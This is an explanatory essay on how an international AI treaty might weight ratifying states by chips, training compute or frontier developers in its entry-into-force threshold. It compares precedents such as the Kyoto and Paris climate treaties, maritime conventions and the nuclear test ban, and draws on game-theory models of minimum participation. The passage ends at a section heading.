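# Choosing the quantity that weights ratifying states in an AI treaty's entry-into-force threshold

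## What is a weighted entry-into-force threshold, and has anyone drafted one for AI?

A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. After negotiators settle the text and ministers sign it, each state approves it at home, and the treaty usually takes effect only when enough states have done so. A clause near the end defines "enough". Most such clauses count states. A few also add up the states' shares of some quantity. The Paris Agreement on climate change, for example, could take effect only once the states that had joined accounted for a set share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

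An agreement to limit or supervise advanced AI could also use a weighted threshold. Its drafters would have to decide what to add up, and that decision would determine which governments could hold up the treaty for everyone else. The obvious candidates are the AI chips installed in each state, the computation used in its largest training runs, the number of leading AI developers based there, and the chips its factories make.

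### From signature to entry into force

A state that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join. Under the general law of treaties, it must then avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, but it does not yet have to meet the treaty's obligations. Ratification is the later step in which the state formally consents to be bound, usually after a domestic vote; a US president, for instance, needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. Treaties often list acceptance, approval and accession as alternatives with the same legal effect. Entry into force is when the treaty becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. States that ratify later join one at a time, and states that never ratify stay outside, however many others have joined.

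The trigger usually takes one of three forms. The simplest is a number of states. The UN treaty on marine life in the high seas needed 60 ratifications. AZERTAC's *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold* (2025) reports that Morocco and Sierra Leone brought the total to 61 in September 2025, which set the treaty to take effect the following January. Other treaties name particular states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, plus forty other states. A weighted threshold requires the ratifying states to hold between them a set share of some quantity, called the weighting quantity.

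A plain count of ratifications gives Sierra Leone the same weight as the United States. That does little harm when a state's promise is worth keeping whatever its neighbours do. It works poorly when the promise is a restraint that a rival could exploit, because a government will then want to know which other states have made it, and a count of sixty ratifications doesn't show that. A weighted rule lets a cautious government ratify early without fear of being bound alone.

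### The rule as a formula

Write *w* for the amount of the weighting quantity that a state holds. Its share *s* is *w* divided by the total for all the states that the treaty counts. If R is the set of states that have ratified, the treaty starts when

$$|R| \ge n \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i \in R} s_i \ge q$$

The threshold is met when at least *n* states have ratified and their shares add up to at least *q*. Treaties normally enter into force after a short delay.

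Suppose the drafters of a treaty among five invented states require three ratifications (*n* = 3) and a share of 60 per cent (*q* = 0.6), and are choosing between two weighting quantities.

| State | Share of quantity A | Share of quantity B |
|---|---|---|
| Arland | 45% | 10% |
| Borvia | 30% | 15% |
| Cestria | 12% | 65% |
| Dolmen | 8% | 10% |
| Estmark | 5% | 0% |

Under quantity A, if Cestria, Dolmen and Estmark ratify first, they hold only 25 per cent of the total. Borvia's ratification raises this to 55 per cent, still short of the 60 per cent threshold. Arland is therefore an indispensable state, because the other four together cannot reach the threshold. In general, a state is indispensable when its share is larger than 1 − *q*, which here is 40 per cent. Borvia, the second-largest holder, is not indispensable, because Arland, Cestria and Estmark can start the treaty without it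 on 62 per cent. Borvia and Cestria could still block the treaty together, because they hold 42 per cent between them.

The number of ratifying states matters too, though less. Arland and Borvia together hold 75 per cent, well over the threshold, but the treaty cannot enter into force until a third state, such as Estmark, ratifies it.

Under quantity B, the same three early ratifiers hold 75 per cent, so the treaty starts at once without Arland or Borvia. Cestria now holds the veto, even though the drafters changed only the quantity they add up and kept the same 60 per cent threshold and number of states.

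Drafters must also choose the date of the figures and the level of *q*. If Arland's share of quantity A fell from 45 to 39 per cent between negotiation and ratification, it would lose its veto under a rule that used current figures but keep it under one that froze the original table. A higher *q* gives more states a veto. At 75 per cent, any state with more than a quarter of quantity A can block entry into force alone, so Borvia would have a veto as well as Arland.

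### From chip factory to trained model

Describing the four AI candidates requires some terms that one proposed treaty already defines carefully. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published the full draft in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines AI chips as integrated circuits designed primarily for AI computation. These include Nvidia's graphics processors and the custom processors that some cloud companies design for themselves.

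Chips differ greatly in speed, so simply counting them would be misleading. Computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents instead. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which Scher and colleagues put at 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step on a computer. A training run is the process that adjusts a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and training compute is the total number of FLOP that the process uses. The draft counts later fine-tuning as training too. Training compute is easily confused with chip speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. At full speed, sixteen H100 chips take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and about two years to perform 10^24. Ten thousand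 of them would perform 10^24 in a little over a day, though real runs fall well short of full speed. Scher and colleagues give about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025.

A frontier developer is a company or institute, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that trains models at or near the best current capability. People disagree about how close a developer's models must be to qualify.

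Each candidate quantity is measured at a different point in the chain that runs from making AI chips to using them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC's most advanced work depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft identifies this sequence as the best place to apply controls. Server makers build the chips into racks, which a cloud company or an AI developer installs in a data centre. A developer runs thousands of chips together to train a model, and then the same chips, or others, run the finished model for its users.

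| Weighting quantity | Point on the chain | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Chip output | Factory | Capacity made during a set period, in H100-equivalents |
| Installed stock | Data centre | Capacity in place on a given date, in H100-equivalents |
| Compute of the largest training runs | Use of the chips | Total operations, in FLOP |
| Number of frontier developers | Organisation that trains the model | A count of companies and institutes |

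The points can lie in different countries. A developer with headquarters in one state may rent a data centre in a second and fill it with chips made in a third. Weighting by chip output would then credit the third state, weighting by installed chips would credit the second, and weighting by number of developers would credit the first. Training compute could be credited to either of the first two, depending on whether the treaty assigns it by the location of the machines or by the headquarters of the company that controls them. The two columns of shares in the invented example could easily be two of these quantities.

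### What the existing AI texts provide

Two AI treaties have reached the ratification stage, and both count ratifications without weighting them. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. It takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified, including at least three Council of Europe members, as JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature* (2024) reported. The Dutch government's treaty database entry, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, showed 21 signatories in October 2026 and one ratification, by the European Union on 15 May. The European Union is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed four more ratifications, at least three of them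 from members.

The list of signatories also shows how little a count of ratifications has to do with AI. Andorra, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Uruguay have all signed. If those four ratified, the convention would enter into force without the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, which have signed but not ratified, and without China, which has not signed.

China's own project has a lower threshold. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to create a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) points out that Article 15 requires only three ratifications, so the organisation could begin work with three members before the other 26 signatories decide whether to join. He sees a problem for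 its early decisions, because a quorum is two-thirds of the members, which is only two in a body of three. China was the first to ratify, in November, and the organisation had 38 founding members by then, according to a foreign ministry spokesman quoted in Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

Low ratification counts are defensible for both treaties because neither requires a state to give up an advantage that its rivals would keep. One commits each party to standards it can apply at home, and the other sets up a body for cooperation.

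Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil's unofficial 2023 draft, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, would ban AI systems that take more than 10^24 FLOP to develop and regulate those above 10^21. It would still enter into force 60 days after the second ratification, even if neither state had a frontier AI developer. This low threshold has some merit, because the yearly review conferences could begin early and a major power could still wait for its rivals before ratifying. But major powers would have to negotiate that timing privately, because nothing in the treaty would delay the obligations of one that ratified first.

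Scher and colleagues handle the problem by building their agreement around the United States and China. The two countries form the initial Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and inspectors from both must approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP. The proposal bases this design on who could undo a halt. It estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up around six months into a US-only pause, and that somebody else would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a pause by both countries without wider enforcement. Other states would join later, under some pressure.

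Although the draft treaty is detailed, it has no condition for entry into force. Parties must locate and register their large chip clusters within 120 days of entry into force, and the first review conference takes place three years after it, but the provisions on duration and withdrawal don't establish when the treaty takes effect. MIRI's summary covers all fifteen articles and describes no such rule. The natural reading is that the treaty takes effect when the United States and China both accept it, which would have the same effect as a clause naming them as required parties.

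The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on dangers to human survival, takes a similar view in its proposal for a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. The treaty would let a network of government AI safety institutes pause development when they judged the risks unacceptable. Its proponents say it would be effective only with both the United States and China, but their published summary does not include a weighted trigger.

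The compute thresholds in these proposals determine which training runs a treaty restricts, not whether enough states have joined for it to enter into force. No known AI treaty or published draft contains a weighted entry-into-force threshold, whether based on compute, chips or anything else. (No established source reports the global AI treaty that some web pages say was ratified in 2026.) The case for any particular weighting quantity therefore has to rest on data about chips, models and companies, and on the record of treaties on other subjects.

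## What quantities have earlier treaties used, and how did they turn out?

Treaties on the ozone layer, the climate and shipping have all used weighted thresholds, but with very different quantities. Some weighted states by the harm they caused, others by the ships on their registers, the dangerous cargo landed at their ports or the capacity of their ship scrapyards. The nuclear test ban treaty instead lists every state that must ratify, and these states were chosen based on whether they had nuclear reactors.

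| Treaty | Quantity | Threshold | Adoption | Entry into force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Consumption of ozone-destroying chemicals in 1986 | 11 ratifications; two-thirds of world total | Sept 1987 | Jan 1989 | 1.3 years |
| Kyoto Protocol | Industrialised states' carbon dioxide in 1990 | 55 ratifications; 55% of that group's total | Dec 1997 | Feb 2005 | 7.2 years |
| Paris Agreement | Greenhouse gas emissions, latest reported | 55 ratifications; 55% of world total | Dec 2015 | Nov 2016 | 0.9 years |
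| Ballast Water Management Convention | Merchant fleet | 30 states; 35% of world tonnage | Feb 2004 | Sept 2017 | 13.6 years |
| Hazardous and Noxious Substances Convention | Dangerous cargo received in the previous year | 12 states; 40 million tonnes | May 1996, revised 2010 | Due Nov 2027 | 31.6 years |
| Hong Kong Convention | Merchant fleet and ship recycling capacity | 15 states; 40% of world tonnage; capacity equal to 3% of their own fleets | May 2009 | June 2025 | 16.1 years |
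| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Possession of reactors | All 44 listed states | Sept 1996 | None | 30 years so far |

The treaties' histories are more useful than the last column for comparing the quantities, because they show which governments each quantity made important. The last column can't be used to rank the quantities, since the treaties required very different things of their members. A treaty that required little could easily enter into force sooner with a badly chosen quantity than a demanding treaty with a good one.

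### Harm caused

The Montreal Protocol cut the use of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its entry-into-force clause, *Article 16* on the UN Environment Programme's website, set a start date of 1 January 1989, provided that at least eleven states or regional organisations representing two-thirds of the world's estimated 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified by then. The protocol took effect on that day, according to the UN Treaty Series text held by Qanoon.om, an Omani legal database. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Protocole de Montréal relatif à des substances qui appauvrissent la couche d'ozone* now lists 198 parties.

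The Montreal Protocol weighted states by their consumption of the chemicals it restricted. The heaviest users had the most to give up, and their absence would have done the most damage to the ozone layer. The base year had already passed when negotiators adopted the text, so no government could increase its weight by using more. When the United States ratified in April 1988, it could be sure that the treaty would not bind it until states accounting for two-thirds of global consumption had joined.

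The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for industrialised states only, and its drafters weighted only those states in its entry-into-force threshold. Article 25 required 55 ratifications, including those of industrialised states that together had emitted at least 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide in 1990, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*. The United States had emitted 36 per cent of that total and Russia 17 per cent, according to the Sun Journal.

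At first, neither the United States nor Russia could block the Kyoto Protocol alone. That required more than 45 per cent of industrialised states' emissions, and even the United States fell well short. But the two together held 53 per cent, so if one refused to ratify, the other would have a veto. This happened in 2001, when President George W. Bush withdrew American support. The remaining industrialised states held 64 per cent, but only 47 per cent without Russia, which was not enough to bring the protocol into force. UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* describes the ceremony in Nairobi at which Russia finally delivered its ratification, and the protocol took effect 90 days later.

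The protocol had met its requirement of 55 ratifying states long before it entered into force. Scoop's *Kyoto Protocol to enter into force 16 February 2005* carried the climate secretariat's announcement that the protocol would bind 128 parties, more than twice the number needed. Ratifications by Brazil, China, India and Indonesia counted towards the 55 states but added nothing to the required 55 per cent of emissions, because the base used to calculate that percentage excluded their emissions. A global base would have reduced Russia's share and let large developing countries make up some of the share lost because the United States did not ratify. It would also have given states that were not required to cut emissions a say over when the protocol took effect.

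The fixed base year helped Russia too. Russian emissions fell steeply when Soviet industry collapsed, but the clause kept Russia's weight at its 1990 level.

The Paris Agreement kept both of Kyoto's numbers but changed the base. Article 21, as quoted in the United Nations' notice of entry into force (*Paris Agreement*, 2016), required 55 parties with an estimated 55 per cent of all greenhouse gas emissions worldwide. No state emitted close to the 45 per cent needed for a veto. If a state with a fifth of world emissions had refused, the others would have needed 55 of the remaining 80 percentage points, or 69 per cent. After the United States refused to ratify Kyoto, that treaty's supporters needed 55 of the remaining 64 points, or 86 per cent.

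Emissions were still the harder condition to meet. By 21 September 2016, 60 countries had ratified, enough to meet the required number, but they represented only about 47.5 per cent of emissions (United Nations, 2016). Two weeks later, eleven more parties ratified on a single day, bringing the totals to 74 parties and 58.82 per cent (Harvey, 2016, *11 New Ratifications Trigger Paris Agreement Entry into Force*). The climate secretariat called the speed unprecedented in recent experience (UNFCCC, 2016, *Landmark Climate Change Agreement to Enter into Force*).

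The secretariat had published every party's share in advance, so nobody could dispute the running total as states ratified. Scoop's *Bringing the Paris Agreement into Force* explains that the list used the most recent emissions figures each party had submitted by the day of adoption. The shares were therefore final but rough, because a state that had last reported years earlier kept its old figure.

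Paris's wider base removed the kind of veto Russia had held over Kyoto, but it doesn't explain the whole difference between the seven years Kyoto took to enter into force and the eleven months Paris took. The treaties also differed in other ways, most obviously in what they required of their parties. Kyoto bound some thirty industrialised states to numerical limits, while Paris let each party set its own target, and a government can ratify that sort of promise quickly.

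### Ships on a register

Maritime treaties often weight states by merchant tonnage, the combined size of the trading ships on a state's register. A ship sails under the flag of the state that registers it, and that state is responsible for enforcing treaty rules on board. But owners choose where to register their ships, and some states earn fees by accepting ships whose owners have no other tie to the country. Critics call these registers flags of convenience, since owners often choose them for low taxes and light regulation. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands run three of the largest, and each counts for far more than the United States under tonnage weighting.

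Counting tonnage by where ships are registered is defensible, because Liberia has legal authority over the ships on its register whoever owns them, and a treaty that ignored those ships would miss a large part of world trade. Tonnage measures jurisdiction reasonably well but economic control badly, and an owner in Athens or Tokyo can move a ship from one state's total to another's with paperwork alone.

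The Ballast Water Management Convention measured its threshold against a changing total, the tonnage of the world fleet. Ships take in water for stability at one port and release it at another, with any organisms in it, and the convention requires them to treat the water first. According to *International Ballast Water Convention to Enter into Force on September 8, 2017* (2016), a client note from the law firm Winston & Strawn, the treaty needed 30 states with 35 per cent of world tonnage and would take effect twelve months after that. This threshold was low compared with those of the climate treaties. A single state would have needed more than 65 per cent of the world fleet to block it, and none came close. Even so, the treaty took more than twelve years to reach 35 per cent.

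For the last part of that time, nobody could be sure how close the convention was to its threshold. Indonesia ratified in November 2015, but its fleet turned out to be smaller than its documents had shown, according to the trade publication Seatrade Maritime. Finland took the convention past the threshold when it joined on 8 September 2016. REMPEC's *Global treaty to halt invasive aquatic species to enter into force* (2016), from the UN-backed centre for marine pollution in the Mediterranean, gives the total after Finland joined as 35.1441 per cent of world tonnage, with 52 parties. Finland's fleet was 0.14 per cent of world tonnage by the count in Splash247's *Finland signs Ballast Water Management Convention, will enter into force in 2017*, so the start of a worldwide regulation depended on a state whose ships hardly mattered to the problem.

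Even if the register is accurate, the ratifying states' share can fall. Suppose they have 350 million tons of a world fleet of 1,000 million, exactly 35 per cent. If shipyards then deliver 10 million tons to states outside the treaty, the ratifiers' share drops to 34.7 per cent, although none of them has lost a ship. A frozen table like the Paris one would have prevented this, but after twelve years some of the ships it counted would have been scrapped.

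Doubt about the start date hurt the companies that had to comply. Seatrade Maritime described 12 years of uncertainty, during which manufacturers developed treatment systems without knowing when shipowners would have to buy them.

### Reported cargo

The Hazardous and Noxious Substances (HNS) Convention provides compensation when dangerous cargo leaks, burns or explodes at sea. The shipowner's insurer pays first, and a fund covers damage above the insured limit. Companies that receive the cargo finance the fund in proportion to how much they receive, according to *International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping. The cargo figure in the entry-into-force clause therefore helped ensure that the fund would have enough contributors to pay for a large accident.

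The original conditions, quoted in Algazzar (2021), required twelve states to ratify, including four with at least 2 million units of gross tonnage each. Companies in the ratifying states also had to have received at least 40 million tonnes of contributing cargo in the previous calendar year. Because the clause set an amount instead of a share, nobody needed figures from states that had not ratified.

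The 1996 liability convention needed cargo figures from the states that joined, but they didn't send them. ECOLEX's *International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage*, a database entry on the 1996 text, lists fourteen ratifications by July 2009, two more than the clause required. They included Russia and Liberia, but also Samoa, Tonga and two landlocked countries, Hungary and Ethiopia. The Netherlands and Germany, both large traders in chemicals, had signed but not ratified. IMO's *An Overview of the International Convention on Liability and Compensation for Damage* (2018) describes missing cargo reports as a "serious obstacle" and the duty to report a vast range of packaged goods as a heavy burden. Governments probably also had little incentive to report, because a cargo report identified the companies that would have to pay into the fund, and a government that sent none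 lost nothing while the treaty was not in force.

In 2010 the negotiators wrote a protocol that dropped packaged goods from the calculation, leaving bulk cargo, which ports could count more easily. The protocol also required states to submit a cargo report to join. A state that misses a later annual report loses its status as a contracting state until it sends one. Once the treaty is in force, that state also can't claim compensation until it reports, except for deaths and injuries.

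The better rules did not bring in the large ports quickly. When Canada and Turkey joined in April 2018, the total reached 28.7 million tonnes, or 72 per cent of the requirement (Maritime Professional, *IMO Urges Governments to Implement HNS Convention*, 2018). Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden ratified together eight years later, with 27.8 million tonnes between them (IMO, *HNS.2/Circ.17*, 2026). The last reports for 2025 arrived by 29 May 2026. The final total was 49.5 million tonnes, so the convention will take effect on 29 November 2027 (IMO, *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force*, 2026). Finland has since become the thirteenth member (IOPC Funds, *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol*, 2026).

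IMO's breakdown by state shows that the weight was uneven. The Netherlands reported 11.5 million tonnes and Belgium 9.7 million, while Germany, a much larger economy than either, reported 3.0 million and Slovakia none. The treaty counts cargo where a company receives it after the sea voyage, which favours states with big ports. Without the Dutch cargo, the total would have been 38.0 million tonnes, and without the Belgian cargo 39.8 million, both just short of the requirement. The group could have met the cargo condition without any one of its other members. But it had exactly the twelve states that the treaty required, so the absence of any one of them, even Slovakia, would have delayed entry into force.

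The figures also changed while states were deciding. The eight states that were members before April 2026 reported 21.6 million tonnes for 2025, less than the 28.7 million announced in 2018, when there were fewer members. The published totals don't explain the drop, but a threshold based on the previous year's activity can get further from being met even as more states join.

The drafters accepted this movement and also provided for a fall. Under the final clauses, as reproduced by the legal database i-law, the convention can lapse if cargo in the member states drops below 30 million tonnes in a later year. The members may vote to keep it in force if the total stays above 25 million and the drop looks exceptional. Kyoto and Paris have no similar clause. Their thresholds applied only to entry into force, so a large emitter's later withdrawal would not have ended either treaty for the remaining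 members.

### Fleets and scrapyards

The Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling needed two groups of states with little in common. Flag states have authority over the ships, but according to IMO, almost all ship recycling happens in Bangladesh, China, India, Pakistan and Türkiye. If only flag states had joined, owners would have been obliged to use approved yards that didn't exist, while ships would have gone to yards outside the treaty if only recycling states had joined.

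The drafters therefore used two quantities. According to IMO's *Hong Kong Convention set to enter into force* (2023), the convention needed ratification by 15 states with 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage and recycling capacity of at least 3 per cent of their own combined fleets. Capacity means the highest annual volume recycled in the preceding ten years, according to Maritime Gateway's *Global green treaty on ship recycling to be enforced in June 2025*. A state therefore could not gain weight by announcing a new yard or lose it because of one poor year in the scrap trade.

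If *f* is a state's fleet, *c* its recycling capacity and *F* the world fleet, the ratifying states R had to satisfy

$$\sum_{i \in R} f_i \ge 0.4F \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i \in R} c_i \ge 0.03 \sum_{i \in R} f_i$$

Both conditions depend on the size of the ratifiers' fleet. A large flag state helps to meet the first condition but makes the second harder to meet, because a larger fleet requires more yard capacity. When members had 40 per cent of the world fleet, they needed capacity for 1.2 per cent of world tonnage a year, and with 57 per cent they would have needed 1.7 per cent.

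Bangladesh and Liberia met the Hong Kong Convention's remaining conditions for entry into force when they both joined on 26 June 2023. According to Seatrade Maritime, Bangladesh supplied the recycling capacity and Liberia the tonnage. By the figures in Bureau Veritas' *Entry Into force of IMO Hong Kong ship recycling Convention* (2023), the parties' share of world merchant tonnage rose from under 40 per cent to about 45.81 per cent, with 22 states. The two must therefore have added at least 5.8 percentage points, nearly all of it from Liberia's register. IMO's *Hong Kong Convention entry into force* later listed 24 parties with 57.15 per cent. Of the five main recycling countries, only China had not joined.

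The two conditions ensured that the treaty covered both ships and yards from the start. They also let shipping states and recycling states wait for each other, and the last condition was met fourteen years after adoption. The fleet figure counted ships by their current flag, but the treaty depends on which state has authority over a ship when it goes to the yard, and owners can re-register old vessels before selling them for scrap. Offshore Energy's *Global ship recycling rules go live with Hong Kong Convention* calls flags of convenience a weak link in the convention for this reason.

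### A list of states with reactors

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, and its negotiators were mostly concerned with eight states. Five were the declared nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. The other three were India, Israel and Pakistan, which the negotiators assumed could also test a weapon. Russia, the United Kingdom, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that all eight join before the treaty took effect. Naming the eight was awkward, so the negotiators looked for a neutral criterion that would include them all.

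The Acronym Institute's *The Treaty Provisions*, a disarmament group's account of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty talks, describes how the criterion was chosen. Britain first tried a formula based on which states had made no binding promise to forgo nuclear weapons, but India, China and Israel complained that it singled them out. Britain then proposed the 37 states due to host the main seismic stations or radionuclide laboratories of the treaty's monitoring network. India responded by withdrawing its stations from the network, which made the criterion unworkable. On 28 June 1996 the chairman, Jaap Ramaker, replaced it with one that a state could not escape by withdrawing an offer. The treaty would need ratification by all 44 members of the Geneva disarmament conference that appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of power reactors or research reactors.

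This rule is equivalent to a weighted threshold set at 100 per cent. All 44 states must ratify, including Peru, Bangladesh and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) as well as the United States. A research reactor shows that a state has some nuclear expertise, but that is far from being able to test a bomb. Bangladesh told the conference that it had no nuclear ambitions and that its decision would come down to "budgetary arithmetic". The Acronym Institute says "the camouflage was pretty thin" in the various list proposals.

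India's ambassador, Prakash Shah, told reporters that the negotiators had given 44 countries "an unwanted veto", according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by Permanent Representative of India* (1996). He said that the clause contained "an element of implied coercion", because the treaty could not exist without the signature of a country that had already refused it. The negotiators rejected India's proposal to copy the clause in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plain count of 65 ratifications, which would have let the other countries go ahead without India.

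The complaint is weak legally. Ramaker stated that the article left every state free to decide, and the committee's report recorded that it placed no legal obligation on a state outside the treaty. The complaint is stronger politically, since the list made India publicly responsible for the failure of a treaty that nearly everyone else supported. The list probably hardened a refusal that was coming anyway, and it allowed that refusal to keep the treaty from entering into force for everyone. India's foreign minister told parliament that the clause appeared only after India had announced its refusal (Gujral, 1996, *Statement Re*), and India's main demand throughout was a timetable for nuclear disarmament. The American negotiator said that India simply wanted to keep its nuclear option (RFE/RL, 1996), and India's nuclear tests two years later support him.

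Several delegations wanted a waiver that would have let the states that had ratified put the treaty into force among themselves after a few years, but Russia, China and Britain opposed it. The final text provides only for conferences on how to speed up ratification, which some delegates nicknamed "handwringing" conferences. The members also can't shorten the list through the treaty's amendment procedure, because that procedure becomes available only after entry into force.

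Thirty years on, the treaty has 179 parties but is still not in force. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither. The ninth state is Russia, which ratified in 2000 and revoked its ratification in 2023. Russia cited the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group; the US Senate had voted the treaty down in 1999. The nine states include two of the three whose governments refused a waiver.

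The treaty has been of some use even without entering into force. States have carried out fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945, and the monitoring network operates. But the inspections that could settle a dispute over a suspected test require an executive council that will exist only after entry into force. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, and no one has the authority under the treaty to inspect.

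## How can one tell a good weighting quantity from a bad one?

A weighting quantity is good if reaching the threshold means that enough states have joined for the treaty to work and that no rival outside it can exploit their restraint. Clauses that set such thresholds are known as minimum participation rules, and *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes them as an answer to states' uncertainty about whether others will cooperate. Economists have modelled these rules since the early 1990s, mostly for pollution treaties and mostly with a plain count of members.

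### Why a minimum helps

*Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard model of environmental treaties, in which each country pays for its own pollution cuts but every country benefits from them. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Without a minimum participation requirement, the model typically predicts a stable treaty of only two or three countries.

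Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2012), in *Minimum Participation Rules for the Provision of Public Goods*, show with a small game how a minimum changes this. A player's payoff is

$$\pi_i = e_i - g_i + a\sum_j g_j$$

where *e* is what the player starts with, *g* is what it gives up for the common good, and *a* is the benefit every player receives from each unit given. Suppose four players start with 10 units each and *a* is 0.4, the value in the experiment. A unit given up returns only 0.4 to the giver, so nobody gives and everyone keeps 10. If all four gave everything, each would get 16.

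The players can now join an institution that requires its members to contribute everything they have. If three join, each gets 12, while the fourth keeps its 10 and also gets 12, so nobody wants to be the last to join. Requiring at least four members removes the temptation to stay out, because if one player refuses, everyone gets only 10, including that player.

In equilibrium, the institution either has exactly the minimum number of members or doesn't form. It can fail to form because joining has no effect until enough others join, so a player who expects others to refuse loses nothing by refusing too. The minimum makes early ratification safe, but it puts pressure only on players whose refusal could keep the institution from forming.

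Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, studied identical countries that are unsure whether a coalition will form, and found that requiring all of them to join may be a mistake. Simple arithmetic illustrates the risk. If ten states each have a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently, all ten ratify only 60 per cent of the time, but at least nine do so 91 per cent of the time. The paper also found that the best minimum is fairly robust to changes in circumstances, and that a larger number of countries could improve a treaty's prospects.

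Laboratory experiments by Gerber and colleagues support the opposite conclusion. They compared three rules for groups of four players: a minimum of four participants, a minimum of three, and a minimum of four that dropped to three if the first attempt failed. The minimum of three produced no more institutions than unanimity did, and total payoffs were highest under the two rules that started with unanimity. Gerber and colleagues expect this to hold in more complex settings. That seems doubtful for treaties, since four identical players with perfect enforcement are about the easiest case for unanimity, whereas the nuclear test ban requires 44 listed states to ratify.

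In the model in *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Treaties* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2003), the countries choose the minimum themselves. These countries are also identical, but they have full information. They first agree on a minimum, then decide whether to sign, and then set their policies. The result is a treaty among some of the countries, held together by the minimum. Even countries that don't intend to sign may agree to that minimum, because an outsider benefits from a treaty that its members can't easily abandon. So a government's support for a threshold during negotiations is weak evidence that it will ratify.

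### What changes when states are unequal

Among identical states, a share of the total and a count of members amount to the same thing, so these models cannot help anyone choose a weight. Giving the players in the Gerber game unequal endowments shows what a weight is for. If the members R give up everything, each of them receives *a* times their combined endowment. A state therefore gains by joining only when

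$$\sum_{j \in R} e_j > \frac{e_i}{a}$$

Suppose the five invented states have endowments equal to their shares of quantity A: Arland 45, Borvia 30, Cestria 12, Dolmen 8 and Estmark 5. If *a* is 0.6, Arland gains from a treaty only if the members, including Arland, have more than 75 units in total. With Borvia and Estmark it receives 48, which is more than the 45 it would have kept. With Cestria, Dolmen and Estmark it receives only 42. Arland gains from the treaty of three states and loses from the treaty of four because its return depends on how much the other members give up, not how many there are.

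*Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* (Weikard, Wangler and Freytag, 2014) models unequal countries negotiating the minimum participation needed for a treaty to enter into force, which can be set in terms of membership or contribution. Full participation would be efficient, but a country with enough bargaining power can secure a minimum that the others can reach without it, and then free ride. In the invented example, Cestria receives 60 if all five states join and 64.8 if the other four go ahead alone. It would therefore prefer a threshold of at most 88 per cent, the highest the other four can meet. At 90 per cent, Cestria would have to join for the treaty to enter into force.

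Agreement on any rule may also be unstable. *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements* (Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard, 2011) describes a model by the economist Harstad in which unequal countries, uncertain about costs and benefits, choose the minimum by majority vote. There may be no option that beats every other, so the vote might not settle on one.

In these models, an outsider merely fails to help. A state outside an AI treaty could also overtake the members, so it matters more that the weight measures the right thing. The four tests of a weighting quantity are relevance, stability, measurability and acceptability.

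### Relevance

The weight should reflect the harm a state could do by staying outside the treaty, which depends on what the treaty restricts. Proposals for AI agreements differ a good deal in what they restrict. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which set numerical limits. Those four cap training compute at levels from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. One of them has a separate ceiling for the further training of existing models, and two also cap processing speed, in FLOP per second.

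A state whose machines can handle training runs of up to 10^25 FLOP should count for a lot under a treaty that bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, because its absence would leave a serious gap. It should count for almost nothing under a treaty that bans runs above 10^27 FLOP, because it couldn't carry out a banned run.

Any weight will be an indirect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues would rather limit training by what the finished system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that beforehand, so they limit compute. A weight derived from compute is likewise only a proxy for capability. Drafters can still ask how much of the restricted activity each state could carry on if it alone stayed outside the treaty, including activity that companies might move there.

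### Stability

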